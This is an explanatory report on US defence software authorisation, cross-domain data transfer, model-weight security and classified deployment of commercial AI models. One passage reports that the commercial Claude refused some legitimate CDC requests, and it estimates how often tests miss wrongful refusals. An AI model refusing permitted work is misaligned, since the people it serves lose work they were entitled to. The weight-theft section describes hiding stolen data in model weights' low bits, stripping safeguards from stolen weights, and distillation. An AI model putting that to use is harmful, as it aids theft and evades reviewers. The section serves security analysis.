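The Pentagon's main criticism of its own process is that an authorisation covers a system as it was on one day, while its software may change every week. In 2025 Katie Arrington, then its acting chief information officer, announced that she was "blowing up the RMF". Since then the department has pursued several overlapping reforms.

Under **continuous authorisation**, an official approves a team's way of building, testing and monitoring software instead of approving each version. The team can then release updates without a new review as long as its tests and monitoring keep working. The idea predates 2025. MeriTalk's *Army Overhauls Software Acquisition to Speed Delivery* reports that, under a July 2026 directive, the Army's cybersecurity organisations are to use continuous authorisation and accept one another's assessments.

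The **Software Fast Track** is for software that companies sell to the department. Arrington announced it in April 2025 and planned to start it in June. Companies would supply a list of their software's components and an outside assessment, and AI tools would check both. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Authorization to Operate* reports that the aim was to radically shorten a process that takes months or years.

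The Department of War (2025) announced the **Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct** in September 2025. It has five phases: design, build, test, onboard and operations. It seems too strong to call it a replacement for the RMF, as MeriTalk's *DOD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* does, because the official chart, DOD CIO's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, assigns each of the RMF's seven steps to a phase. The first three steps fall under design and one falls under each of the other phases. Price (2025), in *Understanding the DoD’s New Cyber Security Risk Management Construct (CSRMC)*, likewise argues that the key to making it work is already in NIST's guidance. In June 2026 the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, was still promising changes to the RMF and to authorisations later that year, according to MeriTalk's *DOD CIO Signals More Enterprise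 Tech Deals Following $9.7B Dell Agreement*.

The construct relies more on automation and live monitoring. A watch officer who sees a high risk can disconnect a system from the military network. This could stop an attack within minutes, but could also cut off a working system during an operation. Carroll reports a similar worry about security centres that ask for administrator access to programs they don't fully understand.

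Wills reports that automated checks cut the Army's approval time from seven months to an average of two hours, and that the scan takes about five minutes. In October 2026 the Army opened a related service, Project Gatekeeper, which scans companies' code and prepares the standard documents. Army officials still make the authorisation decision.

The case for all this is that delay is itself a security risk. *Continuous delivery, continuous advantage* (Kroger, 2026) compares a system in use that has 100 vulnerabilities with a new version that has 90. An official who blocks the new version because it isn't secure enough leaves soldiers with the worse one. Bryon Kroger works for Rise8, a software company, so he has an interest in faster approvals. A simple count can also mislead, since one new flaw could be worse than the ten removed. But the official should at least compare the new version with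 the one already running, not only with an ideal.

A scan can find a known flaw in code, but it can't show whether a guard checks badges or whether the numbers in a test file are Secret. Even if software that passes every check is secure enough for most Army systems at any classification level, as one Army officer told Wills, the rest of the system still needs an assessment. Kroger himself complains that people treat continuous authorisation as a certificate to earn once, when it only works if they practise it daily. He wants the department to pay for engineers who can check the evidence as a project goes along.

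Carroll points out that nearly every claim of a very fast authorisation comes from a team that had already built its automated tools and knew its authorising official. A company applying for the first time still has to find the official and learn what they want, and the reforms have barely changed that part. Publishing the officials' areas of authority and their most important controls would take little effort and would probably help newcomers more than another scanning tool.

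AI also adds to the work, because it helps programmers produce more code to check. A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires developers to treat AI-generated code as unverified and test it as carefully as code written by people, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. For proprietary software, they may use only AI services that have formal cybersecurity approval. They must also record which models and versions they used, which should help if a model is later found to have introduced the same flaw into many programs.

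### Britain and Australia

Britain's Ministry of Defence used to rely on accreditors, security specialists who reviewed a system and signed it off before it went into service. In 2023 it began replacing accreditation with Secure by Design. The team that builds or buys a system must now manage its security from the first plans until the system goes out of use, and the senior person responsible for the programme owns the risk. Security specialists still advise and check, but they no longer sign systems off. The government introduced a similar policy for civilian departments in 2024.

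The British approach addresses the incentive problem that Carroll describes, because the same person answers for both a late system and an insecure one. But it also removes a protection that the Pentagon maintains by keeping its authorising officials separate from the people who buy systems, so that nobody under pressure to meet a deadline decides alone that the security is good enough. A British programme leader whose system is a year late may be tempted to accept a weakness that an independent accreditor would have rejected. How well the approach works depends largely on whether the specialists can challenge the leader effectively.

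Australia separates the assessment from the decision more clearly. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's counterpart to the NSA, endorses assessors through its Infosec Registered Assessors Program (IRAP), and many of them work for private firms. An IRAP assessor tests a system against the government's security manual and reports its strengths and weaknesses, but doesn't pass or fail it. For systems up to Secret, an authorising officer in the agency that wants to use the system reads the report and decides whether to authorise it. For Top Secret systems, the directorate supplies the assessors, and its head or a delegate makes the decision.

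The directorate used to keep a list of cloud services it had certified, but it closed the list in 2020 and left the choice to each agency. As a result, Australian agencies can share an IRAP report on a cloud service but have no equivalent of DISA's provisional authorisation to build on. A large department can read the report closely and decide which weaknesses matter for its own data, but a small agency may have nobody able to do this and may end up treating the existence of a report as approval.

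## How authorisation differs from release

A release and an authorisation to operate differ in most respects, but people call both "approval" and sometimes confuse them.

| | Release | Authorisation to operate |
|---|---|---|
| What the official judges | An item, such as one version of a program | A running system, with its computers, network, data and users |
| The question | Who may have it? | Is the risk of running it here acceptable? |
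| Who signs | The office that controls the item, or a review office for public release | The authorising official for that system |
| Evidence | What the item reveals, who owns the rights and who the recipients are | A security plan, test results and a schedule for fixing weaknesses |
| How long it lasts | Usually no end date | Usually up to three years, or for as long as monitoring satisfies the official |
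| A new version | Needs a check for new secrets or restrictions | Needs a review if the change could affect security |
| Another place | The same recipient can usually keep the item at any suitable site | The official at the new site normally has to accept the risk too |
| Revocation | Stops new copies but can't erase old ones | Stops the system |

A release marking stays with the item wherever it goes. For example, a set of Department of Defense slides on simulation carries Distribution Statement A and a review case number, but no list of computers that may display them.

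Under the Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022), an authorising official may delegate other tasks but must make the authorisation decision personally.

An authorisation can need a fresh review after events that change neither the program nor who may hold a copy of it. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* defines a significant change as one likely to have a real effect on a system's security or privacy, and leaves each organisation to set its own criteria. Its examples include a new operating system, a move to another building and a new core mission. A new authorising official also has to review the evidence and sign to accept the risk.

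Agencies can prepare one authorisation package for many identical installations of a system, which NIST calls a type authorisation. The official at each site then accepts the risk for that site by signing an "authorisation to use". The receiving organisation can refuse to deploy it unless the Defense Department's central risk committee has accepted the system's risk on behalf of the whole department.

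### The radar simulation, month by month

The dates below are invented. The simulation has a public engine, an aircraft file that is CUI and a threat file that is Secret.

| Date in 2025 | Type of decision | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 January | Release | Reviewers approve version 1.0 of the engine, with a made-up radar, for the public | Anyone can download it, but the Air Force planners in Virginia can't yet run it on their Secret system |
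| 20 February | Release | The program office gives the planners the complete Secret program | They can store it but not run it |
| 17 June | Authorisation | The planners' authorising official accepts the risk of running version 1.0 until 16 June 2027 | The planners start work |
| 6 August | Release | A team in Germany with an authorised Secret network asks for a copy, and the program office refuses | The team gets nothing |
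| 7 October | Both | The program office sends out version 1.1, which connects to a weather server, and the official wants to assess the connection first | The planners have version 1.1 but keep running version 1.0 |
| 2 December | Authorisation | An assessor finds that anyone on the network can open the simulation, and the official revokes the authorisation | The planners stop that day but keep their copies |
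| 9 December | Release | A programmer finds a real threat figure in the public engine, and the program office takes down the download | Earlier copies remain in circulation |

For 154 days, from 14 January to 17 June, anyone could run the engine at home, but the planners could not run it on their Secret system. The delay was reasonable because the January reviewers were looking for secrets, not for bugs like those outsiders found in Ghidra. Such a bug might expose family photographs on a home computer, but on the Secret network it could expose the threat file and everything else stored there.

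The planners also had the complete software for 117 days before they could use it. They could have shortened the wait by preparing the security plan while the contractor was writing the code. The Defense Department's instruction requires programs to start this work as early as possible, to improve security and reduce cost.

The program office concluded that the German team's work didn't require the threat file, though the team's network may be as secure as the one in Virginia and all its members may hold Secret clearances. The authorising officials in Germany and Virginia can't overrule that conclusion, because their authority covers the risk to their own systems, not the distribution of the program. If the team's mission changed and the program office agreed to send a copy, the official in Germany would still have to decide whether to let it run.

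The December revocation takes effect within a day, and the official can reverse it once the planners fix the access problem. The release of the threat figure cannot be undone, but the figure causes no problem on the Secret network, which is allowed to hold it.

### ChatGPT on GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's website for commercial AI tools, intended for about three million military personnel, civilian staff and contractors. It opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini. On 9 February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* that it would supply a custom version of ChatGPT for unclassified work. The Department of War launched this version, ChatGPT Mil, on 31 August for controlled unclassified information (CUI) at Impact Level 5 (IL5).

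The interval was 203 days, about as long as some Army security reviews take, but it includes building the service as well as checking it. The starting point is also debatable. The department dates its partnership with OpenAI to 2025, and Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* (2026) traces the custom version to a contract that June worth up to $200 million. Counted from that contract, the interval is more than 14 months. The published accounts don't give the date of the authorisation, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 203 days it took.

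In Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), a defence official said that controlled unclassified information (CUI) could not go on a commercial model, so engineers had to build a separate environment. A former official who had taken part in such tests described the general process as "arduous". Staff have to find computing capacity, keep track of users and their security conditions, gather the data the model will use and anticipate what people will ask. DISA builds the environment while the NSA looks for ways for attackers to get in or the model to get out.

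The launch was also later than OpenAI expected. On 16 June Mohammed Husain, who leads some of the company's cyber work, predicted a broader announcement in early July, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (2026). The service arrived about eight weeks after that, and neither side seems to have explained the delay. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that xAI's Grok became available on the same day. One guess is that the department held one product back to launch both together.

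Throughout these months anyone could use the ordinary ChatGPT, and OpenAI had agreed to supply the military version, but staff had no approved place to use it with CUI. The launch gave them hosted access but no right to a copy of the model. It didn't cover classified networks, which OpenAI said would need a separate agreement, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*.

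Disagreement over how a product may be used can keep it off the platform, however secure it is. The Pentagon had also planned to add Anthropic's Claude, but Vincent reports that a dispute over permitted uses derailed the plan. Anthropic wanted contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and use in lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to be free to use the model for any lawful purpose.

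### What accreditation means for a simulation

The department's launch notice called ChatGPT Mil "accredited", meaning authorised, although the Department of Defense had renamed its accrediting authorities "authorising officials" by 2014. People who build military simulations use "accreditation" differently, to mean certification that a simulation is acceptable for a specific purpose.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024) sets out three activities:

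- Verification checks that the simulation matches its developer's description and specifications.
- Validation checks how accurately it represents the real world, for the purpose its users have in mind.
- Accreditation is the decision to accept it for that purpose.

The radar engine shows why the purpose matters. The team could verify the engine by running the published example with the made-up radar, which should give about 84 kilometres.

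Validation is harder, because the equation ignores the curve of the Earth. Over flat ground, a radar can see an aircraft out to roughly this distance:

d = 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

Here d is in kilometres, and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the antenna and the aircraft in metres. With the antenna at 10 metres and the aircraft at 9,000 metres, the limit is about 404 kilometres, so the curve of the Earth does not affect the 84-kilometre answer. But for an aircraft at 100 metres, the limit is about 54 kilometres, and the program's answer is 30 kilometres too long.

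The Air Force could therefore reasonably accredit the engine for planning high flights, if it passed its other tests, but not for low ones. The consequences of the error also depend on the user. A transport crew flying low might make an unnecessary detour. An air-defence unit that used the same program to position its own radars would expect to see a low aircraft 30 kilometres farther away than it could, which is much more dangerous.

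The accreditation record has to identify the version, the data, the intended use and the simulation's known limitations. The Defense Intelligence Agency has the final say on whether a simulation represents foreign forces accurately, so it would judge the simulated hostile radar, while the Air Force would have the final say on its own simulated aircraft. Neither judgement covers whether the computer running the program is secure.

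Accreditation doesn't automatically carry over to another use, just as an authorisation doesn't automatically carry over to another site. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, requires each test agency to accredit a simulation for its own tests, using criteria the agency sets. An agency testing a new aircraft could reuse the planners' evidence but would have to make its own accreditation decision.

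### Why a secure AI model can still be wrong

According to NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)*, the authorisation step is meant to make a senior official decide whether the security and privacy risk is acceptable. For ChatGPT Mil, that means considering questions such as who can log in, where the data goes and whether an attacker could reach it. A model could do well on all of these and still cite a regulation that doesn't exist.

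Assessors check a system's integrity, which sounds like accuracy but mostly means protection against improper changes. If a language model gives a wrong answer because of how it learned to write, its integrity in this sense is intact because nobody has tampered with it.

Updates can also affect security and accuracy separately. A new version of a model might give worse answers about supply rules, but an official might reasonably see little new security risk in it because it runs on the same computers with the same controls. Moving an unchanged model to another cloud could require a full security review without affecting its answers.

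Somebody has to test the model on the task to find out whether the answers are reliable, much as the Air Force would accredit a simulation for a stated use. A logistics office could have ChatGPT Mil summarise 200 maintenance reports and ask mechanics to check every summary. If the mechanics found no serious errors, the office could be about 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors was below 1.5% (three divided by 200). Across 10,000 reports, that could still mean up to 150 summaries with serious errors. The result would apply only to that version of the model and to similar reports, not to other tasks such as drafting contracts.

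A general-purpose chatbot has thousands of uses, so nobody can test them all this way. It seems more practical to test the uses where a mistake would be serious and have people check the rest. ilSoftware.it's *OpenAI lancia ChatGPT Mil, la "versione militare" di ChatGPT* similarly argues that accreditation lowers the risk from the infrastructure but doesn't replace human checking. It reports that GenAI.mil had more than 1.7 million users in the first nine months. Many were under pressure to use it, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told all staff to make AI part of their work every day in a December 2025 memo quoted by Fortune (2026). People given such an order could easily assume that somebody has checked the answers.

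### Mistakes that come from confusing the approvals

The most dangerous mistake is probably to treat approval for one kind of data as approval for all of it. An officer with a Secret clearance might paste a Secret report into ChatGPT Mil because the Pentagon has approved both the officer and the tool. But the tool is authorised only for data up to CUI, so this would be a spillage. Users could also easily paste CUI into the public ChatGPT, because the department deliberately gave the military version a familiar commercial feel.

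An administrator might install a public program on a Secret network because anyone can have it. The network then runs code that its authorising official has never considered. The administrator might also copy a program from that network for a cleared colleague without asking the program's owner.

People also mistake an agreement for a working service. In February 2026 Breaking Defense reported that Grok had joined GenAI.mil three days before Christmas. Nextgov reported in August that officials had signed an agreement around December but had announced no formal deployment since. Breaking Defense may have mistaken the agreement for the launch, or some staff may have had early access. A commander who planned around the December date could have waited eight months for the tool.

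The usual danger with simulations is that people repeat that one is "accredited" without saying for what purpose. A briefing might describe the radar program as accredited but omit that this covers only high-altitude routes, and a planner might then use it for a low-altitude one. A short note such as "version 1.0, high-altitude route planning only" would prevent this. An equally short note for a security authorisation could give the system, data level and expiry date.

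Too much caution also causes mistakes. Staff may treat the public radar engine as Secret because they have only seen it on a Secret network, and refuse to discuss it with a university that has already downloaded it. Officials may also repeat a whole security assessment when they only need to check what differs at their site, a habit the Department of Defense tried to discourage in *Resolving Risk Management Framework and Cybersecurity Reciprocity Issues* (2024).

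## Moving software and model weights between networks

After an official authorises a Secret system, staff still have to get the software onto it. Many classified networks are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the internet or to networks at a lower classification level, so their users can't download updates. Staff bring software in on discs and drives, or through equipment that controls what passes between two networks.

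### Taking a program up

Suppose the Air Force planners in Virginia want version 1.1 of the radar engine. Their staff first check where the file came from and whether anyone has altered it. The contractor signs each release digitally, and if a single character changes afterwards, the signature no longer matches. A valid signature doesn't prove the program is harmless, because an intruder could have tampered with the code before the contractor signed it.

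Next, the staff scan the file on a separate computer. *Data transfers* (2026), part of the Australian government's security manual, tells staff to scan incoming data for malicious and active content and to quarantine anything that fails until someone reviews it. Active content is anything that can run, such as a macro in a spreadsheet. A filter can remove the macro and leave the figures, but it can't do the same for a program, which is almost all active content. Staff therefore also need to run the program on an isolated test machine and watch what it does, which takes much longer than a virus scan.

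The file then has to be moved between the networks. Under a Pentagon rule reproduced by STIG Viewer (2026), computers on SIPRNet, the Secret military network, must have their removable-media drives disabled unless the local authorising official approves their use. Users with approval must follow Cyber Command's procedures. WHS's *Request for Data Transfer/Removable Media Approval* (2011), a Pentagon form, requires signatures from the requester, a supervisor and a data transfer authority. These precautions are reasonable because a drive carried between two networks briefly connects them. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019), attackers and malicious insiders have got into isolated networks this way.

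A data diode is a link that physically works in one direction only, so files can be transferred without anyone carrying storage media between networks. It is often an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. The receiver can't send an acknowledgement, so the sender can't confirm that the file arrived intact. The sending software therefore usually adds redundant data or sends the file more than once, and staff on the Secret side check the signature again.

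Cleared staff then install the program. The contractor's engineers usually can't log in remotely to help, so the instructions have to be good enough for an administrator who has never seen the program.

### Bringing anything down

The main danger when a file moves up to a more highly classified network is malicious code, but when a file moves down it is leaking a secret, which is harder to rule out. A Word document may keep deleted text, and a slide may have a Secret map underneath a harmless picture. Someone can also smuggle information out by encoding it in tiny changes to a photograph. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* describes the ways of hiding data as effectively unlimited, so filtering complex files can reduce leaks but is unlikely to stop them entirely.

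A cross-domain solution is an approved device or service that passes checked data between networks of different levels. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (Adam, 2024) describes three types. The most common lets someone at a Secret computer view and control a desktop on a lower network without moving files. A transfer solution moves files between networks, and a multi-level solution stores labelled data and shows each user only what that user may see.

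A transfer solution blocks everything by default. It ends the sender's network connection, extracts the file, checks who sent it and checks its contents against permitted formats and rules. It may also build a clean copy of a document, leaving out anything that doesn't belong in that format. When a file is moving to a network with a lower classification level, the solution also checks classification markings and searches for forbidden words. If the file passes, the solution opens a new connection to the receiving network and sends it.

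The Air Force's ISSE guard, which CSIAC describes, has separate rules for each direction of transfer. It checks for viruses, file type, digital signatures and keywords, and sends any file that fails a check to a reviewer's inbox. The host unit can require one reviewer or two.

American defence rules require a person to review whichever transfers the organisation specifies, typically those that software can't decide alone. Under STIG Viewer's *Application Layer Gateway Security Requirements Guide* (2025), the reviewer sees the file as it would appear in the program that created it, and approved files must still pass the other filters. Australia is stricter about exports. *Data transfers* requires a trustworthy source, either a person or an approved service, to review, authorise and digitally sign everything that leaves a Secret or Top Secret system. For manual exports, staff also validate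 the signature and search the text for keywords. They must check the full transfer logs for Secret and Top Secret systems at least monthly.

Human reviewers can miss hidden content because it doesn't show in the normal view of a document. They need tools that reveal it, and they miss more as files get longer and more frequent. For manual transfers from a contractor's classified system, DCSA's *Data Transfer Agent Authorization Form* (2020) lists only simple formats: plain text, web pages and three kinds of image. A reviewer can read a page of text completely but may miss a message hidden in an image's pixels. Compiled programs aren't on the list, so planners who correct the radar engine on their Secret network would do better to send the contractor the ten changed lines as text.

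Organisations that want a new cross-domain solution should expect to spend at least two to five years and millions of dollars, according to Adam. Most are better off choosing one from the approved list that an NSA office maintains. Even then they have to patch it regularly and have it re-accredited every year.

### How far behind the secret copy runs

Suppose a vendor releases a new version every 30 days, and transfer and testing take 70 days. If staff can work on several versions at once, a version released on day 0 reaches the Secret network on day 70. By then the vendor has released two more, on days 30 and 60. A third comes out on day 90, and the Secret network gets its next version on day 100. The Secret network is therefore two versions behind for 20 days of each 30-day cycle and three behind for the other 10.

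The lag grows if the same few people must finish one version before starting another. Even if they always pick the newest release, the secret copy runs between two and five versions behind, averaging slightly more than three, and the staff skip four of every seven releases. If the staff could handle versions in parallel and cut the process to four weeks, the copy would never be more than one version behind.

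For a security patch, the delay in days matters more than the number of versions behind. Once a vendor publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, and the secret copy stays vulnerable for ten weeks. To reach an air-gapped network, they still need an insider, an infected drive or a malicious file that gets through the filters, so the delay is less dangerous there than on the internet. The delay is more dangerous for the cross-domain solution, because it receives files from the less trusted network.

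A bad update can also do great damage, and delaying installation protects against some bad updates better than others. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update within hours, so a network with a ten-week delay would never have installed it. In 2020 hackers put malicious code into signed updates from SolarWinds, which sells network management software. The first of those updates went out in March and nobody warned of the attack until December, so a ten-week delay would have made little difference. An air gap would have helped more, because the code needed the internet to contact the hackers.

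Two queues therefore seem sensible. If an incoming file could trigger a flaw, staff could install the fix within days, after a short test. They could leave new features and minor fixes for the ten-week process.

Bug reports have to move down to a less classified network, so few are likely to reach the developer. A crash report often includes part of the computer's memory, and on the planners' system that memory could contain the threat file. Somebody would have to rewrite the report as plain text and have it reviewed, and each follow-up question from the developer would need another review. Usage records also raise the problem of compilation, since a sudden rise in simulations for one region could reveal that the Air Force is planning an operation.

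As a result, a fault that appears only with real data may go unfixed for years. The planners can sometimes reproduce it with the made-up radar on an unclassified computer and send the developer that example instead. Otherwise, the developer needs cleared engineers who can work at the site.

### What a thief gains from a model's weights

Model weights also move between networks as files, but these files can be very large. RAND (2024), a research organisation, expected leading models to reach terabytes in size. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each is two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive smaller than a phone. Copying it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about four and a half hours.

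The ISSE guard accepted files of less than 2 gigabytes, so it would have to receive these weights in more than a thousand pieces. CSIAC describes a tool that splits large files and reassembles them after transfer. Air Force Research Laboratory (2021) lists extremely large file transfers among the functions of ISSE's successor. Staff also need to check the file format, because opening weights in some older formats can run code.

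Moving weights down to a less classified network is much riskier than moving them up. Someone could replace the least significant bit of each weight with a bit of stolen data, probably with little effect on the model's answers. A trillion weights could hide 125 gigabytes this way, and no reviewer could see it.

A thief who copies the weights avoids most of the cost of building the model. RAND cites an estimate that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train, whereas running such a model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. The thief still needs suitable computers and the model's design, though the weights may reveal much of that design. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could also remove the safeguards and distribute an unrestricted version. The copy would remain just as capable of harm even as better models reduced its commercial value.

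Some of a model's value can leak without anyone obtaining its weights. In distillation, a company sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies accused six China-based firms of doing this to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. An air gap would stop distillation, but it would also cut off paying customers.

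### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report grades an AI developer's security by the attackers it can probably stop. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) summarises the levels as follows.

| Security level | Attackers it can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Most professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
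| SL4 | Most standard operations by the world's leading hacking organisations, such as state agencies |
| SL5 | Most of the top-priority operations by the best of those organisations |

The claim for SL5 is weaker than the others, because the definition requires only that a system could "plausibly" stop such operations.

To build the scale, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and armed break-ins. The experts helped score how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, and RAND assigned each defence to the lowest level whose attackers could use the method it blocks. The experts largely agreed about weak attackers and the danger from insiders, but they disagreed much more about what states can do, so the top two levels are less certain. Some methods are surprisingly cheap. A $180 USB cable, for example, can give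 an attacker full remote control of a device.

Later work has extended the scale. *Verifying LLM Inference* proposes checking a hosted model's output to detect covert copying. The goal is to move a developer from SL3 towards SL4 by making a hidden theft take days or years instead of hours. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies five similar levels to the methods behind a model. Methods are harder to contain than weights because an engineer can reveal one in a short conversation.

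The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed plan for the top level. It assumes an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Developers would keep the weights in small enclaves inside an air-gapped network, where only tested and signed code could run. Hardware would limit how fast data could leave each enclave. At one megabit per second, the two-terabyte model above would take about six months to copy. Larger transfers would go on encrypted drives. The draft acknowledges that these restrictions would make it difficult to train one model across several sites.

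Little has been published about how secure developers currently are, and the evidence consists mostly of their own commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's policy for its ASL-3 security standard, which covered threats from criminals, corporate spies, employees and untargeted state hacking. This roughly matches SL3. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard against states later, and the paper criticises it for not setting a measurable threshold. *Security*, an undated talk on protecting weights, reports that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops. The task force behind the SL5 draft wants developers to have the option of reaching that level by 2028 or 2029, which suggests that none is close to it now.

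### How this compares with a classified network

No official table converts RAND's levels into classification levels. Classification levels are based on the damage a leak could do, while RAND's are based on the attacker. Thiergart and colleagues plan to build the complete SL5 standard on top of the requirements for IL6, the Pentagon's cloud level for Secret data, so they evidently don't think IL6 is enough. They borrow their building rules from facilities that hold raw intelligence. RAND points out that US intelligence agencies have themselves suffered severe breaches.

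Private companies are less able than governments to vet their staff. The SL5 draft sorts staff into five tiers, with deeper checks for those closer to the weights, but calls this only the best approximation of government clearances that a company can manage. It leaves open whether companies will need the government's help. Classified networks are also much easier to isolate, because they don't have to serve millions of customers over the internet.

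Putting a commercial model on a Secret network protects that copy, but the developer still has the same weights in its own data centres. A thief will presumably target whichever copy is easiest to steal.

### Spillage

DISA defines spillage as the movement of protected information from a higher classification or protection level to a lower one. A user may notice it after sending the wrong attachment, or a filter may find a marking that shouldn't be there. CNSS's *National Instruction on Classified Information Spillage* (2008) requires users to report even suspected cases. Staff must then immediately tell the information's owner, the security managers and the incident response centre.

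After a leak, the first step is to stop the information from spreading, for example by disconnecting a server, while preserving evidence and keeping essential work going. A team then establishes what leaked, where it is now and who could have seen it. It also asks whether the information was properly classified and whether investigating further would make the damage worse.

The clean-up can range from deleting a file to giving up the disk. Staff may also relabel the disk at the higher level and move it to a suitable system. The choice depends on the gap between the two classification levels, the cost and the effect on the mission. If the equipment stays under the agency's control, CNSS generally lets staff isolate the information and postpone the full cleaning until the equipment leaves.

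Staff have more places to search for leaked text when an AI system is involved. Suppose a planner pastes the Secret threat file into a chatbot authorised only for CUI. Answering the question doesn't change the model's weights, but the text may remain in the chat history, logs, backups and any notes the system keeps about its users. If the chatbot searches a document library, it may also hold a numerical version of the file that a keyword search won't find. Staff have to clear all of these, along with any answers that repeated the file's figures to other people.

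If the model was trained on the file, deleting the file doesn't remove what the model learned from it, and neither does training the model to refuse questions about the radar. The safest remedy is to return to a version from before the spillage and repeat the training without the file. This is feasible only if the developer kept that version and recorded what went into each later one. The agency could also relabel the model as Secret and move it to a Secret network, but its CUI users would lose access to it.

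Staff would have to copy the model to a system authorised for Secret data before testing whether it has learned the radar's power. The test may involve typing in the real figure or getting the model to produce it, and doing either on the original system would be another spillage.

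## Running commercial AI models on classified networks

Commercial language models reached American secret networks in 2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT opened to the public. The Pentagon came to depend on one of them, Anthropic's Claude. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over two limits on how the military could use Claude, and the Pentagon took more than seven months to remove it.

### The first deployments

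Microsoft said in May 2024 that it had put OpenAI's GPT-4 on an air-gapped cloud for American intelligence agencies. The model was already running, but the agencies still had to test and accredit it. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, reports that Anthropic said in June 2024 that it was the first AI company to deploy frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose models) on classified government networks. Both statements can be true, because Microsoft had installed another company's model and "deploy" can mean anything from copying the weights onto a machine to having analysts use the model. Neither company seems to have published its authorisation, so outsiders can't tell which company's model was first used for classified work.

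In November 2024 Anthropic, Amazon and the defence software company Palantir announced that Claude was available in Palantir's IL6 environment, which can hold Secret data. Accounts differ on when the Defense Department began using Claude. A court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) gives 2024, while Anthropic's petition, described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, gives March 2025. The two dates may refer to different versions of Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the department started using Claude Gov, a version for national security users, in March 2025.

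Competing products were also authorised for classified use, but an authorised service can evidently have few or no military users. In April 2025 Microsoft announced that its OpenAI service was authorised for every classification level, and Google's isolated cloud gained IL6 authorisation a month later. Yet DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* reports that, of the original partners in GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI website, only Anthropic then had models in the department's classified work.

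Much of Claude's classified work was in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for organising intelligence. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI* relays a BBC report that Maven passed data from satellite images and drone footage to Claude and other language models. The models helped analysts identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for their superiors.

### What a classified deployment needs

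A large language model on an air-gapped network needs specialised chips inside the secure site, because the network can't send requests to a commercial data centre. If each chip has 192 gigabytes of memory, a two-terabyte model needs eleven chips for its weights alone, and more for users' documents and conversations. The site also can't borrow capacity at busy times, so it has to buy enough chips to meet demand in a crisis or make analysts wait.

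Staff then need the weights. If the model is open-weight, the agency can copy the file and run it without help. The developer of a proprietary model usually gives a copy to a cloud company or contractor that already has an authorised secret environment, and that company hosts the model for the agency. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic only supplied Claude to the department or a contractor, and couldn't then read prompts, alter the model or switch it off. Anthropic can't patch a deployed copy as it would ordinary software, so to change it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which replaces the old one after fresh tests.

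The company needs approval as well as the model. The department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance.

If the model retrieves intelligence reports through a search that checks each analyst's permissions, access to its answers must be restricted too. For example, if a summary draws on one report from a compartment on Iran and another from a compartment on North Korea, only people admitted to both compartments may read it. The software therefore has to record which documents went into each answer so that the analyst can tell who may receive it.

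Somebody inside the network also has to watch how people use the model. The commercial Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes stop it. Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic can't see the scores, and they don't affect the answers. They are useful only if government staff read them and have the authority to act. The prompts may be Secret, so any log of them needs the same protection as documents at that level.

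Finally, the model needs testing on the work it will do. Cloud companies and the department test each new Claude model, without Anthropic's supervision, using prompts that imitate real tasks. They compare its answers with people's answers and with earlier results. In 2025, the commercial Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which showed the need for such tests. The agency's own questions would have revealed the problem, while a general biology test might have missed it. Rare failures are much harder to find. If a model wrongly refused one request in 10,000, a test with 1,000 prompts would miss the problem about 90% of the time.

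A good model may do much less on a government network than at home if it isn't connected to other software. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes an official who pays for Claude privately and gets four hours of government work done in 20 minutes. The official blamed GenAI.mil's limited usefulness more on its lack of connections to email and other software than on the quality of its models.

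### Anthropic's two limits

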